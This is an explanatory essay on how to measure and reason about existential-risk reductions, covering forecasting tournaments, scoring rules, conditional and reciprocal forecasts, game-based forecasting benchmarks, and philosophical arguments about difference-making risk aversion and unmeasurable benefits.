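A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. But calibration isn't enough. Someone who knows that 10% of dams fail, and gives every dam a 10% probability of failing, is perfectly calibrated even if she can't tell a sound dam from a leaking one.

Scoring rules reward a forecaster for telling them apart as well. Under the Brier rule, her penalty is the square of the difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 10% risk of failing and reports a probability of r. She should expect a penalty of:

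0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r²

This is lowest, at 0.09, when r is 10%. If she reports 0% or 20% instead, it rises to 0.10. A scoring rule is proper if, as here, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also proper. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, prefer it for rare events, because a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens.

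The Brier rule penalizes small errors very little. If the risk is really 10% and the engineer reports 9%, her expected penalty rises only from 0.0900 to 0.0901, a difference far too small to detect from one dam's outcome.

Neither calibration nor scoring can check a forecast of extinction. Calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and humanity can go extinct only once. Scoring is possible only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, while one who gave it 0% gets none. Forecasters therefore get the best score by saying 0%, whatever they believe. Evaluators can at best test forecasters on other questions and hope that their skill carries over.

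### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, who had good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their estimates. FRI offered bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

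FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity, and in the question about AI, extinction included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Median estimate for the period to 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
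| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if participants had methodically updated on evidence. They think participants more likely looked for support for what they already believed, since a wrong forecast about 2100 would not embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

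Participants who commented on FRI's announcement gave more mundane explanations. One said they usually waited over a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Their team had about a dozen members, most of them using anonymous usernames.

The gap may also partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If worried experts were more likely to join and stay, the experts' median is too high to represent their professions.

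The wording of a question can affect estimates far more than the factors above. In a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage, though the examples given with the question also differed. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on experts, because most had settled views, and on superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. The employee added that researchers have barely studied forecasts of very low probabilities.

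### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, FRI knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts.

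Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was about 0.01 million.

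These results are little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction to trust, because participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how high they put the long-term risks. The experts' better results on AI are some reason to prefer their views on how fast AI will improve, but all four measures concern what AI systems can do rather than whether they will kill anyone.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

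FRI has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the probability of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

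Estimates of extinction risk depend even more on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% on a similar question, which people at a Harvard University discussion answered before it began. Likely reasons for the difference include a self-selected audience, different wording, answers in bands instead of exact figures, and more than two years of progress in AI. An evaluator who compared two such surveys to see whether a programme had lowered the risk would be measuring all of these differences along with the programme's effect.

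An evaluator would do better to ask the same people for two estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round survey in which 272 experts each estimated how severe various harms would be over five years under two scenarios. An expert's general pessimism affects both answers, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it. Selection is still a problem. Where the organisers could track invitations, only 20% of the people they invited completed the survey. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so some risks had as few as 34 raters.

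### The smallest change experts could detect

The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by five percentage points in their estimates of the probability of extinction. If a project's staff claimed that it lowered this probability by 0.01 percentage points, that disagreement would be 500 times as large as the claimed effect.

This disagreement doesn't by itself make their judgement useless for measuring a change, since two bathroom scales may differ by five kilograms and still both show that somebody has lost one. But forecasters who disagree about the size of a risk usually disagree about the size of a reduction too. Even if everyone believes that a project would remove a tenth of the risk, the experts' median implies a reduction of 0.6 percentage points and the superforecasters' median implies 0.1.

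Forecasters will also disagree about what share of the risk the project removes. Suppose that each one estimates the reduction in percentage points, and that these estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average reduction of d, by the same standard as for the dams, the evaluator needs this many independent forecasters:

n = 7.85 × 0.5² / d²

She needs eight forecasters if d is half a percentage point, about 200 if it is a tenth of a point, and about 20,000 if it is a hundredth. Surely fewer than 20,000 people have studied human extinction seriously. Even with that many forecasters, she would learn only what such people believe on average. As with the bed nets, a larger sample doesn't remove a bias, such as a mistaken assumption that all the forecasters share.

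### Predicting other people's forecasts

Researchers have proposed several ways of improving the instrument. One is reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting each other. In the version that Karger and colleagues described in 2022, it works like this:

1. The organisers choose people with good forecasting records and divide them at random into two teams that work separately.
2. Each team forecasts the risk and also predicts the other team's median forecast.
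3. The organisers compare each prediction with the other team's actual median and reward accuracy, often within days.

If the first team expects the second to work hard at finding the truth, its best guess about the second team's answer is its own best guess about the truth. Honest effort is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its strategy alone. But it is also an equilibrium for both teams to say 5% because each expects the other to. The organisers therefore have to prevent collusion and make lazy guesses unattractive.

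In earlier experiments, people who predicted one another's forecasts were often about as accurate as people scored against real events, but those experiments used questions on which evidence was available. If two teams have read the same mistaken report, reciprocal scoring rewards both for repeating the mistake, and Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception.

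The results of the 2022 tournament are hard to interpret. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every source. This supports the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be good at predicting events. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their colleagues well.

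Readers can also easily mistake a prediction about other people's answers for a prediction about the world. FRI had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the expert panel, after critics showed that it had misreported a question of this kind.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Asking experts to forecast the risk if a government adopts a policy and the risk if it doesn't can give the wrong sign for the difference between p0 and p1. Governments often act where they see the most danger, as engineers do when choosing which dams to strengthen, so an honest expert may forecast a higher risk with the policy than without it, even if the policy reduces risk.

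Suppose the world is equally likely to be tense or calm. Without a treaty, the risk of nuclear war is 10% in a tense world and 1% in a calm one. A treaty would halve the risk in either case, but governments sign a treaty in 80% of tense worlds and only 20% of calm ones. So half of all worlds have a treaty, and 80% of those are tense.

- Risk if governments sign: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%
- Risk if they don't: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

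A perfectly informed forecaster would give these two figures, which make the treaty look dangerous. To find its effect, the evaluator has to compare the same mixture of worlds with and without the treaty. The risk would be 5.5% if no government ever signed and 2.75% if all of them did, so the treaty halves it. Karger and colleagues give the example of a carbon tax that looks useless because politicians adopt it only once Florida is under water.

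They propose asking instead how the risk would change if a government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. Forecasters then don't have to consider what sort of world would adopt it. But no government will adopt the policy this way, so nobody can score the answers against events, and the organisers have to rely on reciprocal scoring.

To illustrate how they hope their methods will help, Karger and colleagues imagine a 10% risk that a biological catastrophe wipes out humanity. In their example, a policymaker who follows a trusted expert's advice cuts the risk to 8%, and one who uses the best results of those methods cuts it to 5.7%. Karger and colleagues call these figures guesswork. Even the smaller cut, of 2 percentage points, is 200 times the reduction of 0.01 percentage points considered above.

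FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a different sort of conditional question. FRI asked its panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, and many of the questions on risk required the panel to consider specific scenarios for AI progress. If the panel thinks that disaster is less likely when progress is slow, it doesn't follow that a government could prevent a disaster by slowing progress. Progress might be slow because of a war, for example, or because AI turned out to be less capable than people had expected.

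### Early questions that would change the estimate

Nobody can wait until 2100 to learn whether a forecast was right, but forecasters can name earlier events that would change their minds. Karger and colleagues suggest arranging such events in a tree, with each branch leading to a new forecast of the catastrophe. To choose the events, they define an evidence ratio:

evidence ratio = difference between the mean forecasts on the two branches / average standard deviation within a branch

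They also add a small constant to the denominator. Suppose forecasters think there is a 10% chance that two nuclear powers' navies will exchange fire before 2030. On average, they put the risk of nuclear war by 2070 at 14% if this happens and 4% if it doesn't. The standard deviations are six and two percentage points, so the ratio is 10 / 4, or 2.5. If the question is instead who will win a baseball championship, the forecast of nuclear war is 5% whoever wins, and the ratio is zero.

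The event has to be reasonably likely as well as have a high ratio. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would change everyone's estimate, but if its probability is below one in 100,000, the question will almost certainly resolve as "no" and leave the estimate unchanged.

The ratio measures how much forecasters *think* they would learn from the event. A false theory that they all share can produce a very high ratio. An event can also be a good warning sign without being a useful target for intervention. If navies clash because their governments distrust each other, an agreement to keep ships apart would reduce clashes but might leave the risk of nuclear war almost unchanged.

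In the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI and those least worried largely agreed in their forecasts on 45 shorter-term questions, so the answers could do little to settle their disagreement about extinction. Settling it would require questions on which the two groups make different predictions, and there may be none that resolve soon.

### Whether governments should ignore the numbers

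In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't object to such estimates in academic work or private decisions.

They start from the premise that a government owes people a justification they could not reasonably reject when it restricts their freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models. A probability is not such a justification by itself, so whoever supplies it has to explain where it came from. They then argue that none of the three possible explanations works.

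- **Past cases.** Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough to serve as a reference class.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory predicts technological progress or how people will govern it.
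- **Judgement.** A forecaster may ask others to trust her intuition, but intuitions differ too much. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, which is at least 100 times the estimate at the lower quartile of the superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

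These numbers are so large because the two forecasters are predicting different events, and one may get easier ones. If they predict the same events, most of that luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only one in 100 of those would involve a risk below 1%, where the forecasters differ, so an organiser who chose only such questions would need just 1,000 to 1,500. A test of that size could feasibly identify people who exaggerate small risks in general. It wouldn't show that someone who is good at predicting rare accidents is also good at predicting extinction, so a weaker form of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about records still holds.

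They also give reasons to expect exaggeration. People who think that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the infinite penalty for calling an event impossible encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the high end of their range. This last reason is less convincing. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That average is her actual probability under the ordinary rules of probability, even though it is proportionally much closer to the higher figure.

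Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. They think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also do well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, but someone who thinks a government must also justify leaving people exposed to a danger won't accept this.

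Another reader raised a difficulty that matters more to an evaluator, that p0 may have no clear meaning for AI. For asteroids, p0 is the risk if nobody deflects them. With AI, people create the danger, and companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want systems that follow instructions. It's unclear which of this work to exclude when estimating the risk without any effort to reduce it. Two experts who give the same estimate may have different baselines in mind, so subtracting a policy's p1 from each estimate would measure different effects. An evaluator can reduce this problem by describing one policy and asking what would happen without it if ordinary product development continued.

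### Scoring forecasts in simulated worlds

Researchers can save a computer game, change one thing and play both versions to the end, which they can't do with history. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight.

Forecasters receive a report on a game after 60 turns and predict what will happen up to 210 turns later. To test forecasts of an intervention's effects, the researchers make the intervention in a copy of the saved game, let the copy continue and score the forecasts against what happens in it. The two interventions they tried were turning a civilisation into a republic and giving it 500 extra gold.

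The researchers tested nine AI language models. On average, each model's forecasts were closer to what happened in the changed world when the researchers told it about the change. The gain ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. In another check, they gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, an "if" clause that changed nothing, and its Brier penalty stayed almost the same (0.165, compared with 0.169 without the clause). The penalty rose to 0.360 with the change to a republic, so the model was evidently responding to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". But a higher penalty means worse forecasts, so this check doesn't show that the model predicted the effect correctly.

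The simulations also produce many disasters, and a companion analysis found a serious weakness in the model's forecasts of bad outcomes. For each civilisation, the model estimated a level that the treasury had only a 10% chance of ending up below. In forecasts about 180 to 210 turns ahead, the treasury ended up below that level around half the time.

Only ten people have taken the test so far. They answered 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Among 30 AI models, scores in the game correlated moderately (0.43) with scores on real-world questions, so some forecasting skill seems to carry over. But that comparison used ordinary forecasts, not forecasts of an intervention's effect. Lee and colleagues describe the interventions as demonstrations, and warn that skill in a game with fixed rules and programmed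 opponents may not transfer to a world where people adapt.

They also propose running each saved game many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs. An evaluator with such a simulator could run 13,500 copies of a dam with the works and 13,500 without them, measure the fall in risk from 10% to 9%, and see which forecasters predicted it. The method would be most useful for dangers that engineers can already model well. To use it for human extinction, programmers would first have to write the rules for how a civilisation dies out, and a high score would show only that a forecaster understood those rules.

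## Whether it matters that the difference cannot be shown

Suppose a donor can pay for either the net programme or the dam programme, and each would save 200 lives in expectation. Many donors would choose the nets, and they could argue for that choice as follows:

1. A donor should want to make a difference.
2. The net programme will almost certainly make one, because about 200 more children will live.
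3. The dam programme will almost certainly make none. Even if the dam stands, the probability that it owes this to the works may be only 1.1%.
4. So if the two programmes save the same number of lives in expectation, the donor should choose the nets.

A donor who uses this argument only to break ties loses nothing in expectation. But a donor who minds making no difference will also choose the nets when the dam programme would save 210 or even 300 lives in expectation. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this attitude difference-making risk aversion. They argue that it conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better.

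To see how much such a donor might give up, suppose she values saving n lives at √n. Each further life then adds a little less value than the one before, a common way to model risk aversion. Saving 200 children almost for certain is worth √200, or about 14. If the works never do harm, they have a 1% chance of saving 20,000 people, which is worth 0.01 × √20,000, or about 1.4. To match the nets, the dam programme would need a 10% chance of saving the town, which would mean eliminating the whole risk of failure. It would then save 2,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many as the nets.

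Greaves and colleagues use "the difference a donor makes" to mean how much better things turn out than if she had done nothing. It doesn't depend on how directly she is involved. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Greaves imagines an animal lover who could work in a shelter, but who may help more animals by taking a job in a bank and paying for three shelter workers with half her salary.

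Even in this sense, wanting to make a bigger difference isn't the same as wanting a better world. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who is about to join the rescue after a landslide. If the landslide was severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it was mild, he will save two and one will die. If he only wants to make the biggest difference, he should hope it was severe. This hope does no harm, because Jon can't choose how severe the landslide was, but similar preferences can affect what people do when they are uncertain about the results.

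### Risk to the donor's record and risk to the world

Evie, another character in the paper, has $1,000 to give away. She believes that preventing human extinction does the most good per dollar in expectation, but the probability that her gift will decide whether humanity survives may be one in a trillion trillion. If she gives to a global health charity instead, she will very probably do a modest amount of good. Greaves and colleagues say that, anecdotally, many people choose global health even when they accept that extinction work has the higher expected value. These people often say that extinction work is too risky.

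Someone is risk averse about a quantity if she prefers a certain amount of it to a gamble with the same average, such as $100 for sure over an even chance of $50 or $150. Evie's explanation works only if she is risk averse about the good that she does herself. Humanity was in danger of extinction before she decided anything, so a gift that lowers the danger doesn't add a new gamble. If she says instead that she ignores tiny probabilities, that explanation also works only if she is concerned with the good that she does herself, because the probability that her gift matters is tiny but the probability of extinction may not be.

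The two kinds of aversion can favour different programmes. Suppose the donor is responsible for both the 100,000 children and the town, and can pay for only one programme. For simplicity, assume the number of child deaths equals its expected value.

| Programme funded | Total deaths if the dam stands | Total deaths if it fails | Probability of failure | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 800 | 20,800 | 10% | 2,800 |
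| Dam | 1,000 | 21,000 | 9% | 2,800 |

If she thinks that a disaster twice as large is more than twice as bad, she might score each outcome by the square of its death toll. The average score is then about 43.8 million with the nets and 40.6 million with the dam works, so she should strengthen the dam to get the lower score. But if she cares only about the worst possible outcome, she should buy the nets, because that outcome is 20,800 deaths with the nets and 21,000 with the dam works. Greaves and colleagues likewise say that aversion to bad outcomes for the world can count for or against reducing catastrophic risks, though one might expect it to count in favour.

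### Swap and sweeten

Greaves and colleagues use an example called "Swap and sweeten" to show that difference-making risk aversion can lead an agent to choose worse prospects for the world. Someone is about to flip a fair coin, and the agent can do nothing or choose A, B or C. The table shows how good the world will be in each case, and how much of that is due to the agent. The sweetener, x, is any positive amount.

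| Option | Goodness if heads | Goodness if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A and C both give the world an even chance of 10 or 20. They differ only in which side of the coin gives which result, so a benevolent agent should be indifferent between them. B is the same as C except that it adds x if the coin lands tails. She should therefore prefer B to C, and so also prefer B to A.

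B is better than A in a sense that philosophers and economists call stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. Both A and B are certain to reach 10 and have a 50% probability of reaching 20, but only B can reach 20 + x.

An agent who is averse to risk in her own difference sees these options differently. A adds 10 for certain, while B adds either nothing or 20 + x. If she values her difference by its square root, A is worth √10 and B is worth half of √(20 + x). She prefers A whenever:

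√10 > ½ × √(20 + x), which means x < 20

A footnote in the working paper gives the limit as 2.5, but the square-root rule gives 20. If x is 19, she turns down an even chance of 10 or 39 for the world and takes an even chance of 10 or 20.

The swap between A and C resembles the problem of the four kinds of dam. Out of 1,000 dams, the works might save ten and ruin none, or save 91 and ruin 81. The town's prospects are the same in both cases, but a difference-making donor has to care which is true, because in the second case there is an 8% chance that her money destroys the town. She can't find out from failure rates, so her choice depends on a figure that nobody can measure. This is awkward for an argument in favour of measurable work.

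She could reply that stochastic dominance is too strict. A weaker rule, statewise dominance, only forbids choosing an option if another is at least as good however the coin lands, and better in at least one case. A passes this test because it is better than B if the coin lands heads. Difference-making risk aversion always satisfies the weaker rule when one person is choosing, but can violate it when two people choose.

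### Rio and Renzo

Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. Safe saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. If both choose Risky, exactly one will succeed. The table gives the total lives saved, minus the harm.

| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Renzo chooses Safe | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
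| Renzo chooses Risky | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

Suppose x is 0.5 and both men use the square-root rule. Each man values Safe at √1.5, or about 1.22, and Risky at half of √4, or 1. Both therefore choose Safe and save three lives in total. If both had chosen Risky, they would have saved four for certain. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat of goodness, because each man follows his own preferences and together they choose something that both know is worse for the world.

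Benevolent people can also fail to get the best result. Two friends who would be happy to have lunch anywhere together may guess wrongly and go to different restaurants. But their mistake comes from a false belief, which a phone call would correct. Greaves and colleagues prove that if everyone maximises the same expected utility and agrees about the probabilities, the best joint plan is always stable, because if one person could do better by departing from it, the plan with that change would have been better. Rio and Renzo, by contrast, would each still prefer Safe however long they talked.

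Rio and Renzo would choose correctly if they were averse to risk in the difference they make *together*, because two Risky projects are certain to save four lives in total. But it's hard to say why the group should include only the two of them and not everyone who is trying to help. If it includes everyone, they are close to caring about the world as a whole. Greaves and colleagues admit that their argument isn't conclusive, since someone could hold that true benevolence is sometimes collectively self-defeating. They find that view unattractive, because benevolence seems to be a virtue partly because people who have it tend to make things better.

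Another difficulty is that the aversion needs a definite idea of "doing nothing" to measure differences from. Greaves and colleagues grant this for the sake of argument. St Jules (2024) has considerable sympathy for the aversion, but objects in *Better difference-making views* that it gives this default a special status. He adds that almost any action might backfire, so a sufficiently cautious donor may end up doing nothing.

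### Unknown probabilities

Some donors would accept a low probability of making a difference if they could be confident of the figure. They object to extinction work because the probability is largely a guess. This is ambiguity aversion, a preference for gambles with better-known probabilities. For example, many people would rather bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Ambiguity aversion is closer than risk aversion to the objection that a difference can't be shown.

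Greaves and colleagues answer that this aversion, too, has to be about the difference the donor makes. The total risk of extinction is already very uncertain, and they see no particular reason to think that work to reduce it makes the world's prospects more uncertain.

Their argument from collective defeat also applies. Suppose two donors each choose one of the urns, and one ball is drawn from each urn. The first donor wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the second wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and the equivalent of 10.5 with the unknown one. If both donors choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save 10.5 with the unknown urn and ten with the known one. If both are sufficiently averse to ambiguity, they choose the known urn. However, ambiguity aversion can respect stochastic dominance on reasonable definitions,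 so "Swap and sweeten" is no objection to it. The case against an ambiguity-averse donor is therefore weaker than the case against Evie.

### What the donor may want for herself

Someone who gives to a bed net charity can look back on children who are alive because of her, while someone who gives to prevent extinction has most probably made a sacrifice that changed nothing, and may feel that it added no meaning to her life. Greaves and colleagues accept that a desire for meaning can make difference-making preferences understandable, and don't claim that such preferences are always wrong. But if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent, they think it is incoherent to look for it in choices that go against benevolence.

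This is a good reply to a donor who says she wants to do the most good. It doesn't refute a donor who openly wants some of her giving to have visible results, or who believes that compassion or justice requires her to help people who are poor now. Greaves and colleagues mention compassion and justice as other possible reasons for choosing global health.

### Why unpredictable lives get less protection

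Society may also neglect lives like those below the dam. Lipsitch and colleagues argue that people usually take more care to protect predictable statistical lives than the same number of unpredictable ones.

Low probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to underestimate them. For example, a dam with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years without a failure. If it does, an owner who divides failures by years will estimate the risk as zero.

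People can also have rational incentives to act as if a low probability were even lower. Suppose a company worth $500 million owns a dam whose failure would do $2 billion of damage, and the company can't lose more than it is worth. Safety work that cuts the risk of failure by one percentage point prevents $20 million of expected damage but saves the company only $5 million, so the company won't pay more than $5 million for it. Lipsitch and colleagues call this kind of underprotection a market failure, and suggest remedies such as regulation and compulsory liability insurance. An insurer responsible for the full $2 billion could lower the company's premium by about $20 million if the company did the work.

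These reasons explain the neglect but don't justify it, and Lipsitch and colleagues find no ethical reason to treat the two kinds of lives differently. The invented programmes support their view, because the works lower each townsperson's risk of dying by five times as much as a net lowers a child's. It would be odd to tell the townspeople that their interest counts for less because they would all die on the same day.

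Some moral philosophers would still disagree. On one view, called partial aggregation, many fairly serious harms can together outweigh a more serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. Its supporters have to decide how to count a small risk of a serious harm. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few, but says that the most popular versions of partial aggregation imply otherwise.

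### Adding up many dams, and only one humanity

Lipsitch and colleagues add that lives which are unpredictable to one decision-maker may become predictable across a whole society. Suppose that a government strengthens 1,000 dams on separate rivers. About 90 will fail, give or take nine, instead of about 100. If the works never do harm, the probability that they save at least one town is:

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

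So the premise that the works will almost certainly make no difference is true of each dam and false of the whole programme. (That is still far too few dams for an evaluator to measure the effect reliably.)

Pooling also shows that collective defeat can happen even when projects are less neatly linked than Rio's and Renzo's. Suppose 1,000 donors each choose between a net programme that saves 200 children and works that lower one dam's risk by two percentage points, which saves 400 people in expectation. Under the square-root rule, every donor chooses the nets, and they save about 200,000 children. If they had all chosen dams, they would have saved 400,000 people on average, with about a 99% chance of saving more than 200,000.

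Pooling many projects doesn't offer the same reassurance about human extinction. Suppose that 1,000 projects each lower the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, for a total of one point. Assuming that none can do harm, there is still a 99% probability that all of them together make no difference. Including projects against different dangers, such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, doesn't help, because they all protect the same humanity. Evie therefore can't get the reassurance from pooling that a government with many dams can. But she doesn't need it to count the lives equally, because the people below the town's dam would have just as much reason to want it strengthened if it were the only dam in the world.

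### The comparison with insurance

People often defend work on unlikely disasters by comparing it to insurance. Suppose a house worth $400,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. The owner pays $500 for a policy whose expected payout is $400. In 999 years out of 1,000 she gets nothing back, and few people would call her foolish. If she can sensibly pay for protection she will probably never use, it seems a donor can too.

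The comparison works because the homeowner wants to avoid ending up poor. As *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* explains, people buy insurance when they prefer a certain amount of money to an uncertain amount with the same expected value. If the homeowner were instead averse to risk in the difference that the policy makes, she would never buy it, since it almost always costs her $500 and very rarely gains her $399,500.

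A supporter of measurable work can reply that homeowners have evidence that insurance works, because an insurer covers thousands of houses, some burn down every year, and homeowners can see those claims being paid. Nobody has seen a project to prevent extinction work when it was needed, and no outside insurer exists to calculate a fair premium. The comparison with insurance therefore shows why protection can be worth having even if it will probably never be needed, but it isn't evidence that this protection would work if it were.

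### Feedback

That worry gives even a purely benevolent donor a reason to prefer measurable work. Greaves and colleagues note that experiments and feedback are far less able to guide efforts against man-made extinction risks than efforts in global health, so judgements of effectiveness are much closer to guesswork. They make an exception for asteroids.

An example shows what feedback can be worth. Suppose two new programmes each have a 50% chance of saving 400 lives a year and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A third, proven programme saves 200 lives a year for the same money. The funder can find out after one year whether the first programme works, but can never find out whether the second does.

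- **With feedback:** the first year saves 200 lives in expectation. The funder then continues if the programme works and switches to the proven one if it doesn't, which saves 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 200 = 300 lives a year. Over ten years the total is 200 + 9 × 300 = 2,900.
- **Without feedback:** ten years at 200 lives a year come to 2,000.

The two new programmes looked equally good at the start, but over ten years the measurable one is expected to save 900 more lives, because the funder can stop paying for it if it doesn't work. This advantage doesn't depend on the funder wanting credit or a sense of meaning.

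Feedback can expose waste as well as honest mistakes. A survey of households can reveal that a charity left half its nets in a warehouse. But if a contractor uses bad cement and pockets the savings, the dam will probably still stand, and the town may hire him again.

The advantage depends on somebody acting on the results, and it may be too small to change a decision. If Evie thinks that extinction work does 1,000 times as much good as global health, a 45% bonus for measurable work won't change her choice. But she should be more suspicious of the figure of 1,000 than of GiveWell's figures for bed nets, because nobody has been able to use results to correct it. She also has a reason to look for extinction projects with parts that people can test, as they can test the factory's valve.

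## Judging the decision when the outcome cannot be judged

An evaluator who can't tell whether the works saved the town can still judge whether the council decided well. She asks what the council knew or could easily have found out when it voted, what else the money could have bought, and whether its reasons supported its choice. Decision analysts have long judged decisions this way. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes one of them, Ward Edwards, who calls a decision a bet and says its quality depends on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

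The outcome is still useful evidence if she doesn't know everything the council knew. Suppose that a quarter of councils hire careless engineers, whose strengthened dams fail 18% of the time, and the rest hire careful ones, whose dams fail 9% of the time. Learning only that the dam failed raises the probability that its engineers were careless from 25% to 40%, while learning only that it stood lowers that probability to 23%. Once she has thoroughly checked the engineers' work herself, she can learn nothing more about them from the outcome.

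### Outcome bias

People judge a decision partly by its outcome, even when they know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey tested this in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died.

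Across all such pairs of cases, the students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the unsuccessful version higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said they should not, but those seven also showed the bias.

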